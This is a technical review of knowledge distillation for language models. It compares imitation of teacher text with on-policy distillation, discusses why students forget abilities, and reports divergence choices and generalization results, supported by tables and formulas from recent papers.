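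To test the explanation more directly, the May researchers began a student's answers with text the student had written before the training. A good opening helps any model, so they gave the same openings to Llama models for comparison. A Qwen model trained on Llama's answers improved much faster than the Llama models, which suggests that the familiar opening helped it return to its own way of reasoning.

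Another experiment put ten of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and removed them for the test, so that the student would learn to use the teacher's style only when such examples were present. This reduced the damage for the largest Qwen model and for DeepSeek-V3.1, but was less effective for a small Qwen model and a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Putting a different model's answers in the prompt never helped.

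A control experiment shows that a strange voice alone isn't enough to cause the damage. Students first answered in the style of a pirate when asked to, then were trained to give those answers without being asked for the style. This lowered their scores on following instructions but otherwise did little or no harm. The pirate answers came from the student itself, so its usual way of working through a problem may have stayed the same even though its vocabulary changed. "Style" in this explanation must therefore mean more than word choice, which makes the explanation harder to test.

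### Can a student lose its reasoning without copying any?

If copied reasoning causes the damage, training only on final answers should be safer. It was safer in one of the May experiments, which used Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. The researchers trained the models on a teacher's answers with reasoning off, then switched it back on for the tests, and the models lost less of their ability in mathematics.

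Other students have lost accuracy this way. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a reasoning model with seven billion weights on medical answers that lacked reasoning traces. Its accuracy on new medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its responses shrank from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300. The training rewarded short, immediate answers, so the model learned to reason less. Qwen3's switch may have protected it by keeping answers with reasoning separate from answers without it, but the tasks also differed, since the May students trained on general chat.

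When a proprietary model hides its reasoning traces, a student can be trained only on its visible answers. Even if those answers are correct, training on them may cause a reasoning model to stop writing out the steps that made it accurate.

### Is the lost ability still there?

The May researchers trained students on the small Llama model's answers, then trained them again on answers the students had written to general chat requests before the damage. A small number of these answers usually restored the original mathematics scores. The students could have learned almost nothing about olympiad problems from them, so the ability must have remained in the weights even though the students had stopped using it. Harmon and colleagues made a similar point about forgotten facts.

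LoRA could make recovery look easier than it usually is, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and further training only has to cancel its small addition to them. The researchers repeated the experiment with ordinary fine-tuning, which can change any of the original weights. The Qwen students again recovered fully, but the Llama student with 70 billion weights recovered only partly. That student also did worse in both modes of the labelling experiment. It may have lost some of its ability permanently, or it may have needed more or different training to recover.

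Extra attempts didn't fully make up for the damage either. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model got closer to its old score on the olympiad problems as the number of attempts rose to 64, but didn't quite reach it. If the training had only made correct solutions rarer, enough attempts should close the gap, though 64 may be too few for the hardest problems.

Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems restored performance in some students but not others. This is a little surprising if the ability is intact, because the method rewards any correct solution a student finds. The researchers suspect that better settings would have restored more students' performance.

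*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (September 2026) supports the idea that later training can suppress reasoning without erasing it. The experiment compared a model that had trained repeatedly on the same worked solutions with one that had seen them once. After both had trained further on answers without reasoning, the first model's typical response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for the second. Nudging the first model to reason recovered only 6.5% of its extra loss. Its reasoning returned after a few updates on the original base model's correct solutions to problems that were new to all the models. These models also used LoRA, so the warning about frozen weights applies here.

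Restoring a student's lost abilities may undo what it learned from its teacher. De la Fuente and Conmy trained their 32-billion-weight student on its own old answers after it had imitated Claude Opus. Its GPQA score returned to 71%, but it lost much of the behaviour it had learned from Opus. Mixing the two sets of data from the beginning worked better. The student scored 69% and kept most of the new behaviour when about 3,000 of its own answers to general requests were mixed among the 10,000 examples from Claude. It scored only 39% in the single run that used Claude Sonnet's answers to the same requests instead. The benefit therefore came from the student's own writing, not from the variety of the requests.

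### Putting the teacher's content into the student's style

A trainer can also try to remove the unfamiliar style before training. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) studied the related question of why models learned more from GPT-4's solutions than from solutions written by people. They found that GPT-4's text had much lower perplexity for the student models, meaning it was more predictable to them. To separate familiarity from content, they had GPT-4 paraphrase its own algebra solutions and sorted the versions by perplexity. A Mistral model with seven billion parameters scored 30% after training on the more predictable versions and 23% after training on the less predictable ones.

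The unfamiliar human answers also caused more forgetting. Mistral scored 41% on school mathematics before this training. Its score fell to 26% after it trained on people's explanations of common-sense questions, but rose to 46% after it trained on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions. GPT-4 often writes out more of its working than people do, which may account for some of this difference.

Ren and colleagues then had the student write a solution and asked GPT-4 to correct it with as few changes as possible. On most tests, the student learned about as well from these corrected drafts as from solutions GPT-4 wrote from scratch. Li and colleagues use a looser version of this idea in *Beyond the Answer*, where the teacher may also reorder and reword the student's steps.

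Correcting a draft limits the teacher to the student's approach. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead have the two models write each trace together. The student, Qwen3 with eight billion weights, starts with a connecting phrase such as "Okay, let's see." A small classifier detects where the phrase ends and discards anything the student wrote after it. The teacher, OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights, then writes the next piece of the solution until the classifier detects connecting text, and the student takes over. The student also writes the final answer. The teacher writes up to 78% of the tokens in the finished examples.

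Researchers trained the student on answers to 80,000 programming questions, written either by the teacher alone or by the teacher and student together. Training on the teacher's own answers lowered the student's scores on all four programming tests, even though the training data was also about programming. Training on the jointly written answers raised all four scores.

In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) uses a different model to write the reasoning trace for a teacher's finished answer. This Qwen model learned to reconstruct traces from answers using 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max. A second model learned to tell real Qwen traces from reconstructed ones, and the first then trained to produce traces that the second would classify as real. Wang used the resulting model to replace Claude Fable 5's traces in 5,000 programming examples, keeping Fable's answers, and fine-tuned a Qwen base model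 with nine billion weights separately on the original and modified examples.

The table compares the three methods. "Restyled text" means corrected drafts in Ren et al., jointly written traces in Huang et al., and reconstructed traces in Wang.

| Source | Student (billions of weights) | Test | Before | Teacher's own text | Restyled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Mistral, 7 | School mathematics | 41.3 | 59.7 | 56.2 |
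| Ren and colleagues | Mistral, 7 | Algebra | 18.5 | 30.2 | 31.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 25.4 | 22.1 | 36.7 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 | OJBench (programming) | 18.8 | 8.7 | 25.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 | GPQA Diamond (science) | 60.2 | 55.8 | 59.3 |
| Wang | Qwen3.5 base, 9 | HumanEval+ (programming) | Not given | 64.6 | 68.3 |
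| Wang | Qwen3.5 base, 9 | MBPP+ (programming) | Not given | 52.4 | 59.5 |

Restyling helped the Qwen3 student far more than the other two. It was the only one that was already a reasoning model, so it had established reasoning habits that the teacher's text could disrupt. The benefit also depended on how different the teacher was from the student. Training on the jointly written text beat training on the teacher's own by about 17 points with OpenAI's model as the teacher, 3 points with DeepSeek-R1 and 1 point with a larger Qwen3 model.

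Length may explain some of the gain. OpenAI's model often needed more than 40,000 tokens to finish a problem, but the student's tests had a 40,000-token limit. Under that limit, the jointly written solutions were correct more often than the teacher's own, by 11 points on OJBench. With a limit of 64,000, the teacher was slightly ahead. A student that copies the teacher's longer style could therefore reach the limit before finishing. The training was also long, with up to nine passes through the data. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* found that a lower learning rate can greatly reduce this kind of damage.

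Training a student on text in its own wording can still lower its scores. Huang and colleagues also had the student write the whole trace after seeing the teacher's answer, and training on these traces lowered its OJBench score from 18.8 to 14.2. A model that is given the answer can skip the search for it, so its trace may not show how to find one. Training the student on its own best attempts, chosen by the teacher, barely changed its scores.

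Wang's results point to a similar risk. When Qwen3.8-Max wrote both the traces and the answers, the student scored only 47.0 on HumanEval+ and 24.6 on MBPP+, well below the student that learned from Fable 5's unfamiliar traces. Wang noticed that this student often got stuck repeating itself, and guesses that models that learned from other models pass such loops on to their students.

The advantage of the restyled traces over Fable's own is also less certain than it looks from the final scores. The 3.7-point lead on HumanEval+ is six problems out of 164. Partway through training, the student trained on Fable's traces led by ten points, then fell from 66% to 34% before recovering. The student trained on restyled traces led at every checkpoint on MBPP+, which is better evidence, but Wang trained only one student on each dataset. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity,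 because changing a trace's author can change its reasoning as well as its style.

### When the teacher's text stays in the prompt

A demonstration in the prompt can also lead a student away from its own way of reasoning, as happened with the reasoning models that did worse when given R1's traces. The harm lasts only while the demonstration is in the prompt.

A prompt may also change the student's behaviour less than fine-tuning does, even while the prompt is in use. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far a Qwen model with seven billion weights moved from its original behaviour on a task that required choosing the right software tool. The model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original was 0.68 when its prompt included a demonstration for the same request, and 1.26 after fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The prompted model got every request right, up from 42%, though each demonstration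 already contained a correct response. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* similarly reports that fine-tuning on text from another source substantially shifts a model's internal activity and its outputs.

Fine-tuning is also reversible if the owner keeps a copy of the original weights, and with LoRA the owner only has to detach the added weights. But this removes the gains along with the damage. To keep both the gains and the original abilities, the owner can send the fine-tuned student tasks like those it was trained on and send everything else to the original, if there is a way to tell the tasks apart. With prompting, the owner only has to choose whether to include the examples for a given question.

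## Does it help if the teacher corrects the student's own attempts?

A student that trains only on a teacher's text gets no practice continuing from its own mistakes. At the error rate of 1% per step used earlier, it completes 200 steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time. In the other 87% of attempts, it has to continue from a kind of text it didn't train on. An average attempt contains two bad steps if the student always recovers at the next step, but about 114 if every step after the first mistake is bad too. Researchers who study how machines learn from experts had analysed this problem, called compounding error, by 2010, according to *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026). In DAgger, a method published in 2011, the learner acts and the expert then gives advice on the situations the learner got into.

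On-policy distillation does much the same with language models.

### Grading every token

Lu compares on-policy distillation to learning chess from a coach who grades each of the beginner's own moves. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won.

Training starts with a teacher whose weights stay fixed. The student writes attempts at a batch of problems. The teacher then processes each finished attempt and computes the probability it would have given to every token the student wrote. It generates no text, so a single pass is enough. Each token gets a score:

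$$r_n = \log P_T(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}) - \log P_S(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 90%, the score is +0.6, and training makes it more likely. The student then writes new attempts with its updated weights, so the teacher corrects the mistakes the student makes now.

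Lu shows the scores for one wrong answer. The question was about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the correct answer was zero because they melt. The student, a Qwen3 model with four billion weights, treated the question as pure arithmetic. The tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning got large penalties, but the wrong final answer got none because it followed predictably from the text before it. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a single low score, which wouldn't show where the mistake was.

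The method needs no answer key, but this version of it does need the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out most proprietary teachers.

### Ten points in 150 steps

Lu tested on-policy distillation at the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025. The student, the base version of Qwen3-8B, first imitated 400,000 solutions by QwQ-32B, which brought its score on the 2024 AIME to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The teacher for this stage was the finished Qwen3-8B, which has as many weights as the student. Lu had planned to use the 32-billion-weight version, but the smaller one worked slightly better.

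Lu estimates, by extending the trend from smaller collections, that imitation alone would have needed about two million solutions to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation took a ninth of the compute if the solutions already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to write them first. Both figures leave out the compute spent on the first 400,000 solutions, which either method would need. With that included, imitation would have taken about 3.4 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the solutions already existed, and about 4.4 times as much if the teacher had to write them.

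Lu set out to reproduce the Qwen3 result mentioned earlier, in which on-policy distillation took a tenth of the GPU hours that reinforcement learning did. Both methods started from 55.0% on the same test, and distillation ended up scoring nearly seven points higher than reinforcement learning.

Two further experiments suggest why the method is so fast. In one, Lu trained the base model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up in fewer than ten steps. Most of reinforcement learning is a search for a good strategy, and the copy didn't have to repeat that search. In the other experiment, the copy trained on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem and roughly matched its teacher on the AIME. One calculus problem can hardly teach a model competition mathematics, so the training probably brought out knowledge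 the base model already had.

The student gets feedback only on what it writes, so the teacher can't reward a method the student never uses. Similarly, a student that has no information about a company's internal documents won't produce their contents by luck. This is why Lu starts with imitation, which can make unfamiliar tokens more likely.

### Forward and reverse divergence

The scores above are tied to a particular measure of distance between student and teacher. If we average $-r_n$ over the tokens the student might write at one position, we get the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

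$$\sum_v P_S(v) \log \frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)}$$

The forward divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. Both divergences are zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, but they differ in which mistakes they penalise most.

Suppose a problem has two good methods and one bad one, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. One student picks among all three at random, while another nearly always uses the first.

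| Student's probabilities | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The forward divergence is lower for the student that picks at random, because the student with one method rarely uses a method the teacher uses half the time. But the random student chooses the bad method a third of the time, so its reverse divergence is higher. For a single try, the student with one method is clearly better. If that method fails on a problem, though, the student will rarely try another.

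People usually use the reverse divergence on the student's text and the forward divergence on the teacher's. This pairing is convenient when only one sampled token is available at each position, because a token from the student gives an estimate of the reverse divergence and a token from the teacher gives an estimate of the forward divergence. With the full probabilities, a trainer can use either divergence on either text.

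### The case that it reduces forgetting

Supporters of on-policy distillation also say that it causes less forgetting than imitation. In Lu's example, it repaired forgetting that had already happened. The aim was to teach Qwen3-8B the contents of internal company documents while preserving its ability to follow instructions. The chat examples in the table below were Qwen3-8B's own answers to general requests.

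| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the last row, the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, and the prompts had nothing to do with the company. The student got back most of its old ability and kept what it had learned.

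Lu also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate its own answers. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, even though this training should have changed nothing. Lu's explanation is that each batch of text differs a little from the model's average behaviour, so the first updates change the model, and the fixed answers no longer quite match what it would write. A student that keeps writing new attempts doesn't have this problem.

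Di and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why on-policy distillation might preserve old abilities. They treat the original student as a second teacher and ask what compromise training would settle on. With the forward divergence, the result is the ordinary average of the two teachers' probabilities. With the reverse divergence, it is their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one:

$$P(v) \propto \sqrt{P_1(v)\,P_2(v)}$$

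Suppose the original student answers an old question correctly 98% of the time, and the new teacher, which has no training in that subject, does so 50% of the time. The ordinary average is 74% and the geometric mean is 87.5%, so the reverse divergence preserves more of the old ability. But if the new teacher is right only once in 10,000 tries, the ordinary average is still 49%, while the geometric mean is under 7%. The reverse divergence protects an old ability when the teacher is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong. The argument also assumes that something in the training keeps pulling the student back toward its original behaviour.

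### Changing one thing at a time

Most studies that compare imitation with methods that use the student's own attempts change several things at once, including the training text, the loss and the learning rate. Piskorz and colleagues varied these separately in the experiments on medicine, science and Countdown described at the start. They first trained each teacher on the task, so that it had something to teach, and ran every combination three times.

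The student's attempts worked almost as well as the teacher's solutions, with a best average accuracy of 72% compared with 73%. The choice of divergence mattered more. Accuracy was about the same in every set-up with the forward divergence, but ranged from 35% to 72% with the reverse divergence.

On the medical questions, at the lower learning rate, the forward divergence reached 67.0% with the student's text and 68.2% with the teacher's. The reverse divergence reached 69.3% with the student's text but only 5.7% with the teacher's, although that last figure varied widely between runs. The reason lies in how hard each divergence pushes on the score of a token $v$. In the formulas below, $D$ is the reverse divergence at that position:

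$$\text{forward: } P_S(v) - P_T(v) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } P_S(v)\left[\log \frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)} - D\right]$$

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 60% while the student gives it 0.1%. The forward divergence pushes the student toward that token about 80 times as hard as the reverse divergence does. A student that trains on the teacher's text meets many tokens like this and learns little about them from the reverse divergence. The reverse divergence can also produce huge, unstable updates if the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none.

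Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. The lower rate described earlier caused almost no forgetting, while a rate five times as high caused a loss of 11 to 14 points, whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. When the researchers tried a range of learning rates on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's text usually forgot slightly less than those trained on their own text. With the forward divergence, the lower rate avoided most of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy on the trained tasks. A higher learning rate could therefore explain some of the forgetting that people attribute to imitation.

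Training on the student's own attempts did help on harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on Countdown puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four. With either divergence, students that had learned from their own attempts scored 10 to 15% higher than those that had learned from the teacher's text. This advantage didn't reliably last. After further reinforcement learning on the harder puzzles, some of the students trained on the teacher's text did best, even though they had started that stage near 0%.

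In a separate experiment, the researchers told a teacher to reason in Spanish. Nearly all the students switched to Spanish, except those trained on their own attempts with the reverse divergence, which mostly kept to English. The teacher could still continue an English sentence in English, so these students had little pressure to switch. Keeping its own style may help a student that already reasons well in it, since copying a teacher's style can make such a student worse.

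These results come from small students, with at most 1.5 billion weights, and short solutions. The teachers' answers averaged 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound. When the mathematics solutions averaged 622 tokens, training on the student's own attempts with the reverse divergence and the lower learning rate gave the best score. But that score was only 59.0% on MATH-500, compared with 53.1% before training, and the researchers ran each version once. The learning rate still determined most of the forgetting.

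### The teacher's own training

*OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used larger students and found that forgetting also depends on how the teacher was trained. The study started with five Qwen base models and about 50,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five mathematics tests and seven tests of other abilities, such as general knowledge and following instructions.

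| Training | Mathematics | Change | Other tests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | | 51.4 | |
| Imitation of the worked solutions | 47.3 | +16.0 | 48.5 | −2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.4 | +14.1 | 52.1 | +0.8 |
| On-policy distillation from a larger base model | 31.6 | +0.2 | 50.3 | −1.1 |
| On-policy distillation from a copy that imitated the solutions | 44.3 | +13.0 | 47.2 | −4.1 |
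| On-policy distillation from a copy trained by reinforcement learning | 45.5 | +14.2 | 52.1 | +0.8 |

Imitation looks far better than distillation from the larger base model, but that teacher, which has 14 billion weights, scores 33.7 in mathematics, only 2.4 points more than the student. The student closed a tenth of that gap. The worked solutions used for imitation, by contrast, came from a collection made to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

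The last two rows are a better test. Both teachers were copies of the student that had trained on the same problems, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. Both students wrote their own attempts, and both gained at least 13 points in mathematics. But the student taught by the imitation-trained copy lost 4.1 points outside mathematics, more than imitation itself had caused, while the other student lost nothing. Training on its own attempts didn't protect the student from a teacher that had already forgotten some of its abilities.

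A teacher's score is also a poor guide to how well its student will do. The Qwen3-8B base model scored 31.3 in mathematics, while a copy of the smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 19.1 after reinforcement learning. Yet the student scored 16.3 after learning from Qwen3-8B and 20.0 after learning from the copy.

Xu and colleagues think the difference lies in what the teacher's feedback contains. A different base model differs from the student in countless ways that have nothing to do with mathematics, and the student starts to copy those too. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favour the better of the solutions it already writes, so its feedback is more specific to the task. To test this, they took a larger base model and trained it in both ways before using it as a teacher. They also built a second kind of target, which keeps only what that training had changed:

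$$P_{\text{target}}(v) \propto P_{\text{student}}(v) \times \frac{P_{\text{trained teacher}}(v)}{P_{\text{base teacher}}(v)}$$

Here $P_{\text{student}}$ is the student before distillation. If training doubled the teacher's probability for a word, the target doubles the student's probability for that word, before rescaling. The table shows how a student with four billion weights changed after 120 training steps, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

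| Teacher's training | Mathematics, whole teacher | Mathematics, changes only | Other tests, whole teacher | Other tests, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0 | | +0.3 | |
| Imitation | +1.9 | +2.0 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | +12.5 | +14.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Training the student only on the changes halved the forgetting caused by the imitation-trained teacher, which supports the explanation. With the teacher trained by reinforcement learning, the student closed about two thirds of the gap between them, and nearly four fifths when it learned only from the changes.

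The imitation-trained teacher did so badly in mathematics partly because the student rarely wrote anything the teacher would have written. More than 99% of the worked solutions begin with "Okay" or "Alright", as did all the answers in a check on two such teachers. A base model hardly ever starts that way. Xu and colleagues computed feedback only for the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position, which didn't include the teacher's usual openings. The feedback therefore penalised the student's usual openings without directly rewarding the teacher's. When the researchers ignored the feedback on the first token, students of imitation-trained copies gained an average of 3.4 points in mathematics, with one gaining 6.1, and their other scores barely changed.

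Xu and colleagues, following earlier work, used a learning rate ten times as high for imitation as for reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. Given the results from Piskorz and colleagues, that higher rate could explain part of the 2.8 points Qwen3-8B lost after imitation. It could also affect the comparison between the two kinds of teacher, though less directly. The students all trained at the low rate, but the imitation-trained teachers had trained at the high one, which may have made them forget more and pass that loss on to their students. A low rate for the student isn't enough to prevent a loss, since the student that lost 4.1 points had trained at that rate.

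### When an attempt gets too long

The main argument for on-policy distillation is that it corrects mistakes before they compound. But the teacher has to continue from the student's flawed text, and its feedback gets less reliable as that text gets longer.

In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to AIME problems and its 32-billion-parameter student take over after a certain number of tokens. The more the smaller model had written, the less often the larger model reached the right answer. The larger model also became less certain about the next token, but this effect was much weaker when it continued its own text.

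A teacher that is unsure of the next token can't give useful feedback. In the extreme case, it gives every token the same probability, so $\log P_T$ is the same for a good step and a bad one. The score then depends only on the student's own probabilities, and the student can't learn from it which step was right. Liu and colleagues argue that training with an unsure teacher reinforces the student's existing habits. But their formula suggests that in the extreme case, the student's most probable tokens would get the lowest scores, so training would make the student less certain as well.

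Changing the limit on the length of the small student's attempts during training had a modest effect on its final scores. Its average over three years of the AIME was 36.4% with a limit of 3,000 tokens, 37.2% with 9,000, 37.4% with 16,000 and 35.1% with 39,000. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 39,000 allowed more than twice as much text to train on, but lowered the average by about two points.

Di and colleagues describe another way that length could cause trouble. When the reverse divergence combines two teachers, the weight of an opening depends partly on how well the teachers agree about what comes after it. Suppose they agree completely after a wrong opening, but their overlap is only 99% at each step after the right one. Over 500 steps, the right opening loses more than 99% of its weight:

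$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

This is a result about an idealised target, and nobody has shown that it explains the failures of real students.

Liu and colleagues try to keep the student writing text on which the teacher's feedback is still useful. Wherever the student is unsure of the next token, they take its eight most likely choices and check how certain the teacher would be about the token after each one. Training then rewards the choices that leave the teacher more certain. A student with seven billion weights averaged 48.4% on six mathematics and programming tests with this method, compared with 45.8% with ordinary on-policy distillation. With the small student and the 39,000-token limit, the method added 2.9 to 4.9 points on the three AIME tests, but with a 3,000-token limit it lowered the scores. The reward also needs careful tuning. When they made it ten times as strong, the student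 began to repeat itself, since repetitive text is easy to predict.

A simpler solution is to stop the student's attempts early. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, also found that the training signal is stronger near the start of a reasoning trace. Shorter attempts also save money, because the student has to write new text throughout training, and long traces are expensive. *Pass the Baton* (2026) lists other remedies, such as having the teacher rewrite the student's attempt or having the two models take turns according to how well their predictions agree.

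The teacher can also be trained to correct the student's attempts. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) points out that a model that solves problems well when starting from scratch may be poor at recovering from a bad attempt. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) proposes training the teacher on the student's partial attempts before distillation begins. Reinforcement learning rewards the teacher for reaching the right answer rather than for agreeing with the student, so it can learn to abandon a wrong line of reasoning. This extra training uses up some of the compute that on-policy distillation saves, and the teacher usually takes more compute to train than the student.

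## Does a student that matches its teacher on trained tasks match it on unfamiliar ones?

A test can be unfamiliar to a student in more than one way. For a student trained on three-number Countdown puzzles, the four-number puzzles that Piskorz and colleagues used are a harder version of the same task. A word problem about train times is a different task in the same field, and a chemistry question comes from a different field. Most of the forgetting described so far happened outside the field the student was trained in.

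### Good students that got worse

Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation to merge specialist models. They train several copies of a model by reinforcement learning, each on different tasks, then have the copies teach a single student. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well such students do on tasks they weren't trained on.

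Three copies of Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length, were trained by reinforcement learning, each on a different collection of mathematics problems: GSM8K, MATH or DAPO. Each copy then taught a fresh Qwen3-8B on the same problems. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the students reached 97.1% of their teachers' average score. That figure slightly overstates how much they learned, since Qwen3-8B scored 83.4% on GSM8K before this training. On harder competition problems, from the AMC and two years of the AIME, the students did worse than the original Qwen3-8B.

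| Training | Average change on the harder tests (points) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on one collection (the teachers) | −11.4 |
| On-policy distillation from one of these teachers | −8.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on several collections at once | −15.7 |
| On-policy distillation from several of these teachers | −11.2 |
| On-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B | −3.0 |

Distillation from several teachers did less harm than mixed reinforcement learning, which trains one model on all the collections together. It reduced the average forgetting by 28.92%:

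$$\frac{15.73 - 11.18}{15.73} \approx 0.289$$

The students might have copied teachers that had themselves got worse. To check, the researchers used an outside teacher, Qwen3-32B, which beats Qwen3-8B on most of these tests, including the harder ones. The students reached 99.3% of Qwen3-32B's score on GSM8K and MATH-500, but still scored three points below their starting score on the competitions.

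The larger losses are hard to interpret because of how the researchers sorted the tests. They counted a test as in-distribution if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, and as out-of-distribution otherwise, so the second group consists of tests on which at least one specialist got worse. Those tests aren't necessarily unfamiliar. The AIME, for example, is a familiar kind of test for a student trained on DAPO's competition problems. The result with Qwen3-32B is less open to this objection because that model wasn't used to sort the tests, but a three-point loss is small and the researchers didn't repeat the training runs.

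A smaller experiment avoids the problem by fixing the difficulty in advance. The researchers pretrained a model with 100 million weights on artificial mathematics problems requiring 2 to 10 operations, then trained a teacher from it on problems requiring 11 to 14. The student closed 93 to 96% of the gap with its teacher on problems of the trained length, and 76 to 86% on harder problems requiring 15 to 17 operations.

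Answer length may explain part of the loss on the competitions. Most of the training runs cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, while the AIME evaluation allowed 32,768. A student trained on school problems with short answers could learn to stop too early on competition problems.

Adding harder problems helped. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher and a training set of 90% GSM8K and 10% competition-style problems from OpenR1, the student beat the original model on all five tests. It matched its teacher on the two AIMEs, at 86.7% and 83.3%, though these are pass@8 scores, a looser measure than the average over attempts used in the earlier comparison. Adding competition-style problems also makes the test more familiar, so the result is better evidence about choosing training data than about how far a student can generalise.

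The original Qwen3-8B can also help as a second teacher. Adding programming tasks on which it corrected the GSM8K student raised the student's score on the 2025 AIME from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the original model's 65.8%. The student lost only 0.2 points on GSM8K.

### New combinations and other fields

A student can also improve at two skills without getting better at tasks that need both. Wang, Zhou and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B to program using one outside teacher and to read long documents using another. It improved on tests of each skill, but on questions about long programs it scored 44%, the same as before, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%.

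Students did somewhat better on other combinations of skills. After training on programming and using software tools, the student fixed 8.1% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software projects, up from 6.6%. Its teacher fixed 9.8%, so the student closed 44% of the gap. On average, the students scored 18 to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks, depending on the pair of skills.

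To see how the students did in other fields, the researchers gave programming tests to those that the specialists had trained only on mathematics. Most of the scores were lower than the original model's.

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in other fields in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*. They used on-policy distillation to train DeepSeek's students with 1.5 and 7 billion weights on English mathematics problems. Teachers that were further-trained versions of the student brought it close to their own level on Chinese problems, chains of linked problems and even programming. Teachers from a different starting model mostly improved the student on the kind of problem it had practised. For example, Light-R1-14B is better at mathematics than Polaris-7B, but the 7-billion-weight student learned much more from Polaris, which shared its starting model.

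These findings can be reconciled. When the teacher is a further-trained version of the student, the student seems to become more like it in every field, including those that the training problems don't cover. This helps if the teacher is better in those fields, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues' specialists were worse on the harder competitions. Similarly, Li, Kong and colleagues found that JustRL, a mathematics specialist that was weaker than its student at science, lowered the student's science score whether the training problems came from mathematics or science. Qwen3-32B was not a further-trained Qwen3-8B, so their account is also consistent with a student that closely matched it on trained tasks but did not improve on harder ones.

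This pull makes it hard to give each teacher its own subject. In one experiment, Light-R1-14B taught the 7-billion-weight student mathematics, while Polaris-7B taught it science and instruction following. Giving Light-R1 a larger share of the training lowered the student's mathematics scores, because the student then trained less with Polaris.

The choice of practice problems also matters, but the evidence conflicts on how much. Li, Kong and colleagues found that even GSM8K's school problems gave over 80% of the usual gain in mathematics. In *Beyond Prompt Count*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a 30-billion-weight model to teach a 4-billion-weight model, using 48 problems at a time. The student scored 42.8% on competition mathematics after practising on hard problems and 31.1% after practising on GSM8K. The gap barely narrowed when the student wrote about as much text in both cases.

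They also found that the choice of practice problems made a large difference when the teacher was built from the student. With a teacher trained on mathematics, the student scored 46.5% on the mathematics competitions after practising on mathematics and 30.9% after practising on programming. With a teacher trained on programming, it scored 24.8% after practising on mathematics and 34.1% after practising on programming. In both cases, the student did better after practising on problems from the collection used to train the teacher. A teacher's corrections may be most useful on the kind of text it was trained on.

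A student can sometimes outscore its teacher on subjects outside the training tasks. One student was trained on 48 programming problems with a teacher that had been trained on a mixture of subjects. The student's score on graduate-level science rose from 45.5% to 61.8%, compared with the teacher's 45.3%. The student's answers also got longer, but Wang, Lyu and colleagues didn't establish that the extra length caused the gain.

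### Can the student represent its teacher?

A teacher is realizable for a student if some setting of the student's weights would reproduce the teacher's probabilities exactly. A teacher that is a further-trained copy of the student is always realizable, because the student could have the same weights as the copy. A teacher with a hundred times as many weights as the student probably isn't realizable.

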